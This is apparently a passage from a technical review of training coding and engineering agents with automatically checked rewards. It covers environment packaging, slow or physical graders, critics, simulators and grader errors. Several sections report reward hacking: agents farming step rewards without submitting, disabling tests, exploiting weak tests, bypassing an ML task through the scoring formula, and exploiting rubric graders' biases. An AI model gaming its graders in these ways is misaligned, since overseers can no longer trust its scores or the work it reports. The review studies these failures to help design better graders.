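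Before this stage, the team trained the model to imitate 2,500 scripts from a larger model. The combined training improved its results on EnvBench, a benchmark of difficult Python projects, more than ninefold. A second benchmark, Repo2Run, has 420 different projects and instead checks whether each project's tests can load. Given five tries at each, the original model set up 32 projects and the trained one 103, close to GPT-5's 106. Imitation alone reached 98 and reinforcement learning alone reached 77. An automatic reward can therefore train a model to set up projects, but it added little once the model had learned from a stronger one, and the trained model still failed on about three-quarters of the projects.

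The skill also didn't carry over to other command-line work. Of the 80 tasks in an early version of Terminal-Bench, the original model solved eight and PIPer solved four. The imitation stage seems responsible for the drop, since the model trained only by imitation solved two and the one trained only by reinforcement learning solved nine. With so few tasks solved, these differences could easily be due to chance.

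Other teams have found ways to isolate exercises with fewer resources. A typical container takes up more than a gigabyte, and a training step may run a hundred or more at once. RepoForge removed unneeded software and let similar exercises share a container, so 937 stored containers serve all 7,304 exercises, at an average of 102 megabytes per exercise instead of 1.4 gigabytes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces containers with a system that confines each attempt to its own directory and gives it only the Python packages it needs.

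SWE-MiniSandbox reduces the time and storage needed for exercises that were already easy to package. It prepares an environment in about 23 seconds, compared with 90 for containers. Storage for one large collection fell from 295 gigabytes to 13.5, about 5% of what containers needed, though for SWE-bench Verified it fell only to 15%. Three small models gained between 3.4 and 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified when trained with the new system, and between 3.0 and 4.6 when trained with containers. The team kept only the exercises that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 out of 50,000. According to the paper, the others were solvable but needed extra set-up.

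Another approach is to write exercises that are easy to package. The developers of GLM-5 had agents invent command-line tasks with containers and tests, and more than 90% of the containers built correctly. SWE-smith, the source of the 50,000 exercises, plants artificial bugs in 128 projects. *MEnvAgent* (2026) contrasts this method with drawing exercises from a wide range of real projects. SWE-RL's text comparison avoids packaging but has the drawbacks already described.

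### What selection does to the trained model

This filtering favours public, popular projects that have tests and a tidy list of issues and run in one container. The exercises are also small. In SWE-rebench V2, the median human fix changed 34 lines in three files. C and C++ make up less than 5% of SWE-Universe, although much operating system and embedded software is written in them.

A model trained on these exercises might learn habits that fail elsewhere. It could come to rely on having a test suite and an issue that contains all the necessary information. It might also retry commands freely because nothing in a container is permanent, but retrying a command on a live billing system could charge customers twice. But searching a codebase and reasoning about a fault are useful in any project, so the harm might be small.

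None of these teams isolated the effect of selection. Fu and colleagues made the closest comparison when they trained the same models to imitate attempts at exercises from either OpenSWE or SWE-rebench. OpenSWE covers 12,800 projects, and the usable part of SWE-rebench covers 3,300. With one set of tools, the 32-billion-weight model scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. The 72-billion-weight model scored 66.0% and 63.4%, respectively. Broader coverage may have helped, but OpenSWE also has more exercises, and its team built them differently.

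SWE-Universe gives a weaker hint. Training on successful attempts at its exercises raised a model's score from about 31% to over 46% on a benchmark covering several programming languages, and from 50.3% to over 61% on the Python-only SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen team did not train a second model without the languages that are hard to package, so we don't know how much those languages contributed. The V2 team did not use its exercises for reinforcement learning, and it left comparing filtered and unfiltered sets to future work.

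These benchmarks could not reveal much harm from selecting only software that can be packaged, because their own exercises had to be packaged too. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects. A model could improve on it without getting better at working on a system with six services and no tests.

A better experiment would train one model on projects that install on the first try and another on projects that need many tries, with the same number of exercises at the same difficulty. Engineers would package perhaps a hundred exercises by hand from the kinds of system that the pipelines leave out, and use them only to test the two models. At $2,000 to $20,000 each, these exercises would cost $200,000 to $2 million, comparable to the $1.47 million that Fu's team spent on OpenSWE.

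## What happens when the result of an attempt takes hours, weeks or a physical test?

A packaged exercise that restarts reliably can still be useless for training if its grader takes too long. The billing library's tests finish in seconds, but a fatigue test on one landing-gear strut can take weeks.

Engineering work with slow or physical tests combines three difficulties that can also occur separately. The result arrives late, each result is expensive, and a single score covers hundreds of steps. Paint samples left on a roof for a year give a late result but cost almost nothing to leave there. A car crash test takes a fraction of a second but destroys a car. An agent that searches hundreds of versions of a program for the change that introduced a fault gets a result within seconds, using little compute, but the result doesn't show which of its commands helped.

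### Delay and cost

Suppose each update uses 16 exercises with 64 attempts at each, so the grader checks 1,024 attempts. At 30 seconds a check, that takes 8.5 hours on one machine, or 30 seconds on 1,024 machines. If each check is instead a two-week fatigue test, one update needs about 39 years of rig time. Buying 1,024 rigs cuts the wait to two weeks, but more rigs can't cut it further, so a training run of 200 updates would last nearly eight years.

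| Time per check | 1,024 checks on one machine or rig | 200 updates with 1,024 machines or rigs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 200 seconds | 57 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 day | 2.8 years | 200 days |
| 2 weeks | 39 years | 7.7 years |

Overlapping the updates can shorten the total time. If a laboratory started a new batch of specimens every day without waiting for the previous results, 200 updates would take about seven months. But it would need about 14,000 rigs, and each result would come from a version of the model 14 updates out of date. Training tolerates only a small lag. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent report on a model that works at the command line, describes training on attempts that are one update old. It cites experiments on mathematics problems in which two standard methods collapsed when the attempts were eight updates old.

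Overlapping attempts does not reduce their cost. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a rough guess of $0.10 to $1 in computing for each long attempt at a software task. At that price, the 204,800 attempts in 200 updates would cost between $20,000 and $205,000. If we assume a fatigue test costs $500, the same number of attempts would cost $102 million and use up 204,800 specimens. Making eight attempts per exercise instead of 64 would reduce the cost to about $13 million, but on hard exercises far more groups would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

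### A measured case: machine-learning engineering

Machine-learning engineering falls between the bug and the strut. The engineer writes a program that trains a predictive model, and the check is to run the program and measure its predictions on data it has not seen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, report that one run on a standard problem takes nearly 200 seconds on average. An agent usually runs several versions before it submits one, so the time for each exercise is roughly:

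time = attempts × steps per attempt × time per run

With 64 attempts per exercise and 20 runs per attempt, one exercise takes 71 hours of machine time, and an update on 16 exercises takes 47 days. A thousand machines could finish that update in a little over an hour, so this kind of training is expensive but possible.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 12 Kaggle competitions, which are public contests to build the best predictive model. They trained a separate copy for each competition, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. The reward was the score of the model's program on held-out data.

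Their first problem was that quick, mediocre programs crowded out slow, good ones. Many machines run attempts at once and send back results as they finish. The paper estimates how many attempts of a given kind finish in a period T:

n ≈ π × T / Δt

Here π is the probability that the model chooses that kind of program, and Δt is how long the program runs. If the model is equally likely to write a one-second program and a 100-second program, the formula gives 100 finished attempts with the fast program for each one with the slow program. The training algorithm adds up the contributions of finished attempts, so it can favour the fast program even when the slow one scores higher. Slow programs may also hit a time limit and return no score. On one text-classification task, the agent settled on a linear model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65.

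The remedy is to multiply each attempt's contribution to the update by its running time, which cancels the Δt in the formula. With this duration-aware update, the agent found a slower but better method on one task and scored 0.67 instead of 0.62. Across the tasks, the best solutions improved by an average of 3.85%. Running times still fell during training, because the best programs for these competitions tended to be fast anyway. Tasks whose good solutions are slow would be a harder test.

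The formula also depends on machine time being divided between the two programs in proportion to their probabilities. If each machine instead finished each run before starting another, each program's long-run share of results would depend only on its probability, and multiplying by running time would favour slow programs. The correction suits systems that take the first results to arrive. It can't help with a program that times out, because there is no score to multiply.

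Partial credit produced a larger gain. Without it, a program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place gets the same score as one that can't load the data. Before running each program, the training system had another copy of Qwen insert lines that print messages such as "loaded data" at each stage. A program that failed completely scored −10, and each message that appeared added 0.1. A valid submission received its actual competition score, generally between −1 and 1. With seven possible messages, an invalid program could reach only −9.3, so printing messages without solving the problem earned little. The copy that inserted the lines stayed fixed during training. If the model in training had inserted them itself, it would probably have learned to print "loaded data" without loading any. Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22.06% on average, so on these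 tasks the lack of intermediate feedback did more harm than the bias toward fast programs.

The trained model's best scores were, on average, 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Claude used a leading set of agent tools. The trained model did better on eight competitions and worse on three, and Claude produced no valid submission on the other one.

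Yang and colleagues report the best of 128 attempts by a model that had practised on the same competition, with rewards from the grader that also set the final score. The comparison shows that, for solving one known problem, updating a small model can be a better use of computing than prompting a large one for a day. It is little evidence of whether practice on one competition would help with another.

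Measuring the result also doesn't guarantee that the model practises the intended skill. In one competition, the task was to find the phrase in a tweet that conveys the tweet's sentiment. The agent wrote a program that applied the scoring formula directly to the words of each test tweet and picked the best match. It did this without training any predictive model, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from doing so.

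### One score for hundreds of commands

A faster or cheaper grader still produces only one result per attempt, and the group comparison applies that result equally to every token. The T1 model, which has 122 billion weights, can issue more than 300 commands in a single attempt. A batch of attempts uses hundreds of hours of machine time, but a pass-or-fail reward provides very little information in return.

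The T1 team therefore used exercises whose graders report many separate checks, and rewarded the number passed:

r = checks passed / 20

The team based the reward on the number of checks passed, not the percentage, because harder exercises have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard exercise earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1, although both are half done. This makes sense only if each check represents a similar amount of work, and the team describes that as an approximate design principle. An attempt that passes 19 of 20 checks earns 95% of the reward, even if the failed check makes the result unusable.

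The count arrives only at the end of the attempt, so the team used a second network, called a critic, to divide the credit among the steps. The critic reads the attempt so far and predicts the final reward. The advantage at step t is then:

A_t = r − V_t

Here V_t is the critic's prediction just before that step. Suppose an attempt ends with a reward of 0.5, and the critic predicts 0.2 until the agent finds the fault at step 41, then 0.45 afterwards. Every step through step 41 gets an advantage of 0.3, and the later, routine steps get 0.05. The 40 steps before the discovery get the same advantage as the discovery itself, so the critic narrows the useful step down to the first 41 but doesn't identify it.

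A bad critic makes updates noisier than using no critic at all. When the team started with an untrained critic, its predictions were worse than a constant guess for about half of the training run. Training the critic on other exercises first avoided this, but in trials with a smaller model, better predictions did not raise the agent's rewards. A critic can predict only what the grader measures, so if nearly every attempt at a hard exercise gets zero, an accurate critic predicts zero.

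After an imitation stage, the T1 model scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it reached 64.0% after training with partial credit. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward peaked at 47.2%. The difference may not be due to partial credit alone, because the two runs also used different exercises and different starting models, and the team acknowledges that it has not run a matched comparison.

The comparison between the critic and the group method is somewhat cleaner because both runs used the same exercises and reward. The run with the critic scored 56.2% after 10 updates, while the group method scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20. The difference at 10 updates is four tasks out of 89, and repeated tests of the same model can differ by about three tasks.

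Long attempts create other problems. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the training system starts 560, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. A disproportionate share of the cancelled attempts are at the hardest exercises, so this introduces the same bias toward quick work that the Kaggle experiment tried to remove. In another run, a faulty setting made 98.3% of the agent's full summaries of its earlier work fail. The agent then repeated things it had already done, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. Training on those attempts partly teaches a model to cope with failed summaries.

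The finished model also takes an average of 94 turns per benchmark task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning, yet its score on the hardest group of tasks rose only from 30% to 33%. On six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time.

### When the agent collects rewards for steps

A grader can also reward individual steps, which gives feedback sooner but is riskier. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to fix software issues in at most 15 turns. The final reward was 10 for a correct patch, 0 for a wrong one, −1 for submitting without changing anything and −2 for never submitting. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 for a correctly formatted command that ran and used a suitable tool.

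Adding these rewards together produces a bad incentive. An agent that searches files for 15 turns and never submits can collect 6 points, lose 2 and finish with 4. One that submits a genuine but wrong patch after five turns gets 2. A correct patch earns more than either, but this model almost never produced one. After 100 updates, the share of attempts that ended in a submission had fallen from 47.6% to 1.4%. The agent often repeated the same search command until it ran out of turns, while its total reward kept rising.

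Sun and colleagues fixed this with a gate that gives the step rewards only if the attempt ends with a non-empty patch. The share of attempts with a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 updates. However, only 22.4% of attempts changed any code before submitting, so about 71% submitted an empty patch, presumably because the penalty is 1 point for an empty submission and 2 points for no submission. The share of issues resolved stayed at 0.2%, or one in 500.

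Gating therefore stopped the agent from farming step rewards but did not teach it to fix bugs. The team also tried a stricter gate that rewarded steps only when the patch was correct. Submissions then increased more slowly, because the agent almost never produced a correct patch. When a model rarely succeeds, a strict gate leaves it with almost no reward to learn from, while a loose one rewards mere activity. Easier exercises or an imitation stage may work better in that case.

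This affects T1's reward less because the reward depends on the state of the finished work, so running a search command doesn't pass a check. But in trials with a smaller model, attempts still kept getting longer as the agent tried to pass more checks.

### Smaller experiments

A developer can replace a slow test with a quicker one instead of extracting more information from it. Zhou and colleagues noticed that dataset size accounts for most of the running time in machine-learning exercises, so they had language models invent new competitions with only 50 to 200 examples each. Cutting down an existing competition's data would break its grading, because the test set and leaderboard scores are tied to the full problem.

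A model reduces a real competition to its mathematical structure and moves it to another subject, such as from animal photographs to pictures of road damage. It then sets a hidden rule that links each example's features to its label, with some noise. A program generates the data, runs several standard methods on it, and uses their scores as thresholds for partial credit. The average run falls from nearly 200 seconds to under 15. With 1,024 machines and 20 runs per attempt, 200 updates would take about 17 hours instead of nine days.

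The team trained three Qwen3 models this way and tested them on real competitions, where the models won medals 20.3% to 66.9% more often than the same models trained by imitation. These are relative gains, so a rise from 10% of competitions to 12% would count as 20%. Still, the models practiced on tiny invented datasets and were tested on real ones, so this is better evidence of a transferable skill than the Kaggle experiment.

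Small datasets also introduce errors. If a program is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 examples will typically be off by about four percentage points, so the reward will often rank two similar programs wrongly. More attempts can average out that noise, but not the bias against methods that need a lot of data. Those methods will consistently lose to simple ones when trained on 200 examples, and a model might learn to avoid them.

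Whether a small experiment can replace a large one depends on what the engineer wants to know. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that needs only a small experiment. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

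These figures are the company's own, and they come from a test of finished models, so they don't show how much of the gain came from RLVR. But the task has nearly everything RLVR needs. The model is given a fixed goal, the code's running time provides a graded score, and the model can rewrite the code and time it again as often as needed.

Testing whether a new training method will improve the largest models is much harder. A method that helps small models may do nothing for large ones, so the deciding experiment is a full-sized training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A group of eight attempts would need eight such runs. Anthropic encountered a version of this problem when its agents' research scored very well on small models but "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

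In an intermediate exercise, the agent could experiment on models of three small sizes and choose a method, and the grader could then test that method on a model several times larger. This would reward the agent for correctly judging which methods still work on larger models, at perhaps a hundredth of the cost of a full run. It would still miss effects that appear only in the largest models.

### Simulators

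In physical engineering, the usual substitute for a slow test is a simulator, like those for circuits and rockets. A program that estimates when a strut will crack could replace the two-week test in the first table with a calculation that takes seconds or minutes.

The drawback of training on a simulator is that training favors high scores, and a design can score highly because the simulator overestimates it. Suppose a thousand struts would all survive a million cycles, and the simulator's estimates carry a random error of about 10%. The highest estimate will be about 1.32 million cycles on average, nearly a third more than the strut's actual life. With only ten designs, the expected overestimate is about 15%. The error grows with the number of designs compared, and reinforcement learning compares a great many.

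Training can also teach a model to exploit a simulator's systematic errors, as it did with the kernel timer. For example, if the simulator ignores the tiny scratches left by machining, training may favour thin, sharply curved shapes in which those scratches start cracks.

Developers can vary uncertain quantities, such as surface finish and material strength, between attempts so that only designs with some margin score well. This protects only against errors in the quantities they chose to vary. They can also test a few designs on a real rig. Twenty specimens every two weeks would give 520 results a year, far too few to train on directly but perhaps enough to show where the simulator is wrong. The specimens should include the designs that training favours most, since those are the most likely to owe their high scores to a simulator error.

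### Laboratories as graders

Automated laboratories seem to offer a way around simulation, because they already run real experiments with little human help. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out an experiment, instruments measure the result, and an algorithm chooses what to try next. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), that algorithm usually belongs to one of a few established families of search methods, such as Bayesian optimisation. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice as a formula, which in simplified form picks the experiment with the highest value of:

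expected benefit + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The Greek letters set the weight of each term. The search method keeps a statistical estimate of how the conditions affect the outcome and updates it after each result. It penalizes each experiment and is designed to learn as much as possible from a few, whereas RLVR needs thousands of attempts. The search method's estimate also covers only one question, such as which temperature gives the best yield, so what it learns does not make a language model a better engineer.

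Language models work in such laboratories mostly as planners. ChemCrow connected one to 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses, and Coscientist used GPT-4 to design and run chemical reactions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that systems like ChemCrow can automate parts of the cycle from design to analysis within a limited experimental setup, but fall well short of a general scientist who can work unattended. *LabEvolver* (2026) comes closer to learning from physical results. Its agent turns records of laboratory work into notes on skills, strategy and safety and consults them later, but the model's weights do not change.

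A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model's weights on the results of real physical experiments. Companies may be doing this without publishing it, but there are good reasons for it to be rare.

Reinforcement learning depends on making mistakes, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. If 1% of attempts damaged something, a training update using 1,024 attempts would cause about ten incidents, and 200 such updates would cause about 2,000. The training system can replace a damaged software container itself, but someone has to clean or repair a robot.

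Physical results also need interpretation. A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials, used robots to run syntheses and measured the products, but its results still led to a controversy. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* cites this as evidence that physical experiments do not remove the risk of misreading a result. A grader that misidentifies a material would reward the wrong recipe in every update.

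Physical training may still be possible for some kinds of work. Chemists already run small reactions in plastic plates with 384 wells, so three plates could hold all 1,024 attempts of an update. If mixing and measuring took a day, 200 updates would take 200 days and use 600 plates. Coatings, adhesives and battery fluids might suit this approach if a robot can make each sample safely and the measurement is reliable. Results from the small samples would also have to predict how the material behaves in a full-sized product over years of use. For a coating, checking this could mean leaving some of it on a roof to weather.

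## What do automatic tests miss, and can judgement be graded instead?

The billing library's tests have none of the problems of a fatigue rig. But the maintainer might still refuse a patch that passes all of them because the code is clumsy, it breaks something the tests don't cover, or it doesn't really fix the bug.

### What maintainers refuse

In a study published in March 2026, researchers paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers treated each patch like any other proposed change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and decided whether they would accept (merge) it into the project.

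The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers divided every merge rate by 68%, so a score of 100% means that a model's patches were accepted as often as the human ones. After this adjustment, the models' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

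They gave three main reasons. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many patches of the first two kinds, but tests of behaviour can't measure the third problem, code quality. Quality improved from model to model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality.

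The researchers don't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and they expect that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Each model had one try, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The researchers also found weak evidence that the gap was widening by about ten points a year, but it mostly disappears when they count only the leading models.

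The 68% acceptance rate matters for training as well as measurement. Maintainers used as graders would reject about a third of the patches that a maintainer had once accepted. Some of these rejections may come from the artificial setting, since the reviewers lacked the projects' usual automatic checks. Still, any grader that learns from human judgement will reproduce some of this disagreement.

### Work that surrounds the patch

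Passing hidden tests is also a poor measure of work such as explaining a system, writing tests or refactoring (reorganising old code without changing what it does). *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from the data company Scale, assesses all three with a mix of automatic checks and rubrics. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports the results as of May.

| Work | Tasks | Best scores | Typical failures |
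|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 124 | 40s | Reading the code without running it; leaving part of the question unanswered |
| Writing tests | 90 | Mid-40s | Tests that also pass on broken code |
| Refactoring | 70 | Just under 50% | Missing some places that need the same change; leaving dead code behind |

Most models kept the existing tests passing when they refactored, so a reward based on those tests would have credited work that the benchmark marks as incomplete. Models were also unreliable, with success at least once in three tries two to three times more likely than success in all three.

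Some of these failures can be checked automatically, but ordinary training on bug fixes doesn't use those checks. A program can grade a test by planting a bug in the code and checking whether the test then fails. Siegel reports that agents that wrote more tests tended to do worse on this kind of check, so rewarding the number of tests would be a mistake. A program can also find unused imports. The obstacle to training these skills is that somebody has to build the exercises.

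Over about eight months, successive Claude Opus models roughly tripled their score on codebase questions, more than doubled it on test writing, and raised it from under 20% to about 45% on refactoring. Siegel doesn't say how Anthropic trained the models, so the gains could come from rubric rewards, exercises with automatic checks, or general improvement.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests make mistakes in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task separately, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI had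 recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions. Others had misleading instructions, or tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to developers submitting tests to confirm their own fixes, with no reason to allow for different ones.

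The highest score on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the whole set. Weak tests explain some of this, since the engineers judged them the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution during pretraining.

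The maintainers' study found unfair tests to be far less common. It included 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. The sample was small, and human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI's earlier audit of the same benchmark focused on issues that models often fail, where unfair tests are likely to be found because they make easy issues look hard.

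### Why grader errors matter more in training

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of exercises, and 5% of them are right. The grader accepts all 50 right attempts, but it also accepts 5% of the 950 wrong ones, or about 48. Only about half of the rewarded attempts are then right. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, the share of rewarded attempts that are right is:

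p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are right, if f = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

The same grader is therefore quite reliable on easy exercises but nearly useless for identifying correct work on hard ones, which are also the ones a strong model can still learn from.

On a benchmark, this error would raise the model's score from 5% to almost 10%. The score would be misleading, but the model would be unchanged and somebody could correct the score later. In training, the accepted attempts change the weights, and the changed model generates the next batch of attempts.

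How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, gives the relevant formula. Let ρ⁺ be the rate of false acceptance and ρ⁻ the rate at which the grader rejects correct work. A right attempt earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference that training can learn from is:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In the example, J is 0.95, so on average the push toward right answers is 95% as strong as with a perfect grader, even though half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The grader accepted the wrong ones by chance, so they have little in common, and their effects mostly cancel over many updates. If J falls to zero, the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

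This result holds only if every wrong attempt has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose all 48 falsely accepted attempts use the four-year rule, which passes because the tests don't include the year 2100. The rule then always earns the same full reward as a correct fix, so both become more common. By the end of training, the grader may accept every attempt even though nearly half are wrong. The model would also get a perfect score on a benchmark that used the same tests.

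*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats grader errors as random noise with two rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting correct ones. It proposes two ways to correct the training update for these errors. Both improved training on reasoning tasks, with artificial errors and with errors from a real grader. The paper also uses an appeals procedure to estimate how often the grader rejects correct answers. But a correction based on two average rates can't single out the four-year rule, which the grader accepts every time.

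### How reward hacking develops

Reward hacking results from these systematic errors, and the model doesn't have to intend it. An attempt earns reward by accidentally exploiting a gap in the grader, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Later attempts then exploit the gap more thoroughly.

Hard exercises make this worse. If none of 64 attempts fixes a bug but one disables the test, that attempt is the only one rewarded, and the model learns only to disable tests. This may be part of why builders of training environments name reward hacking as a main concern.

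A language model used as a grader can reward the wrong qualities. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as true quality plus the two kinds of error that Zhou's team describes, bias and noise. The biases include giving higher scores to long answers, flattery, and answers that assert their own correctness. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias grows during training. This raises the score whether or not true quality improves, so the training curve can't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a second grader that isn't used in training.

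### Using models to check the tests

The most cautious use of a model's judgement is to keep the tests as the reward and have the model inspect them beforehand. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how this was done for an open model trained with over 100 million attempts. Reflection first confirmed that each grader rejected the start state and accepted the known solution. It then had models read the instruction and the tests to look for requirements that the solver could not have known. It asked about each criterion three times and rejected the exercise if any answer was negative.

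Two agents then examined the surviving exercises by running code. One looked for instructions that allowed several reasonable solutions, and tried to write a reasonable solution that the tests would wrongly reject. The other listed the requirements before it saw the tests, then tried to pass the tests with incomplete work. Tencent's team uses the same two probes, but agents can now apply them to thousands of exercises.

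For command-line exercises, Reflection also gave an agent a list of known reward hacks and told it to get full marks without doing the work. Reflection then discarded every exercise on which the agent succeeded. During training, another model read the submissions that passed, and any it judged to be hacks received zero.

Reflection reports no comparison of Beam with and without this screening, so its effect is unknown. The best evidence that such screening helps is still the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang's team, in which fairer tests added two or three points. Screening also removes practice in working out what an ambiguous request means, as does SWE-rebench V2's filter for clear issue text. Neither Reflection nor the SWE-rebench V2 team measured this loss.

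### Graders that run nothing

A learned grader can replace the tests. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes R4P, a model trained to reason about an issue and four proposed patches and identify which patches are correct. It needs no container and takes under a second per patch, compared with about 50 seconds for running tests.

Showing the model four patches together helps because it can compare them. Models given one patch at a time tended to accept wrong ones. On 1,340 patches, about half of them correct, R4P's judgement matched the test results 72.2% of the time. That was slightly better than OpenAI's o3 and slightly worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much larger general models.

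R4P's 72% accuracy was enough to train a better agent. Xu and colleagues used it as the only grader for an agent based on Qwen3-32B, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%. The formula for J suggests why this worked. If R4P is equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect patches, J is about 0.44, so training favors correct patches less than half as strongly as it would with a perfect grader, but it still favors them. At the agent's starting pass rate, only about a third of the rewarded patches would have been correct.

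The run lasted 300 steps, and R4P's weights stayed fixed throughout. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grader may become less accurate as the agent improves and its patches stop resembling those the grader was trained on. A longer run would also give the agent more time to find patches that merely look right.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, combined a learned grader with tests. Their grader reads the whole attempt, including the commands and their output, and gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the attempt succeeded. The reward is:

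R = 1 + s if the tests pass; −0.5 + s if the attempt is unfinished; s otherwise

A failed attempt therefore can't score higher than a passing one, but two failed attempts can now get different scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with tests alone. That difference is only 15 issues, but the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks.

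| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned grader | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned grader only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

For the work in the last row, Shum and colleagues had compared two early graders that raised the agent's score by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to pick the best of several attempts. When used for training, one produced steady improvement, but the run with the other became unstable and collapsed. The bad grader often scored failures high and successes low. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.9 did not correspond to a 90% chance of being right. Picking the best attempt only requires ranking it first, but training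 uses the scores of all the attempts, so errors further down the ranking also matter.

Both graders were trained on attempts that tests had labelled as right or wrong, so they predict test results. R4P's labels came from SWE-Gym, where many of the tests are unfair. The graders can save time and extend training to code that has no tests, but they weren't trained to score a tidy patch above a clumsy one that also passes.

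### Ranking attempts that all pass

Wu's team, whose small bonus for better debugging appeared earlier, did try to distinguish between passing attempts. The model being trained compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. If both passed, it looks for the one that worked efficiently, made a targeted fix, avoided brittle or unnecessary changes and checked the result. If both failed, it looks for the one that came closer. The copy of the model that judges the attempts sees the human-written patch, which is hidden from the copy that makes them.

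| Attempts ranked | Average score | Solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (tests only) | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| Passing only | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Passing and failing | 33.1 | 44.6 |
| Failing only | 33.2 | 46.6 |

Nearly all the benefit came from ranking failed attempts, which provides a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce this benefit. Ranking the passing attempts raised the average by only one point and slightly reduced the number of issues solved in three tries. Wu and colleagues also recorded how the agents worked, such as how often they ran tests after editing, but they judged the patches only by whether the tests passed. A less brittle patch scores no higher on SWE-bench Verified, so the experiment can't show whether ranking passing attempts improved the patches in the ways the criteria describe.

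### Rubrics

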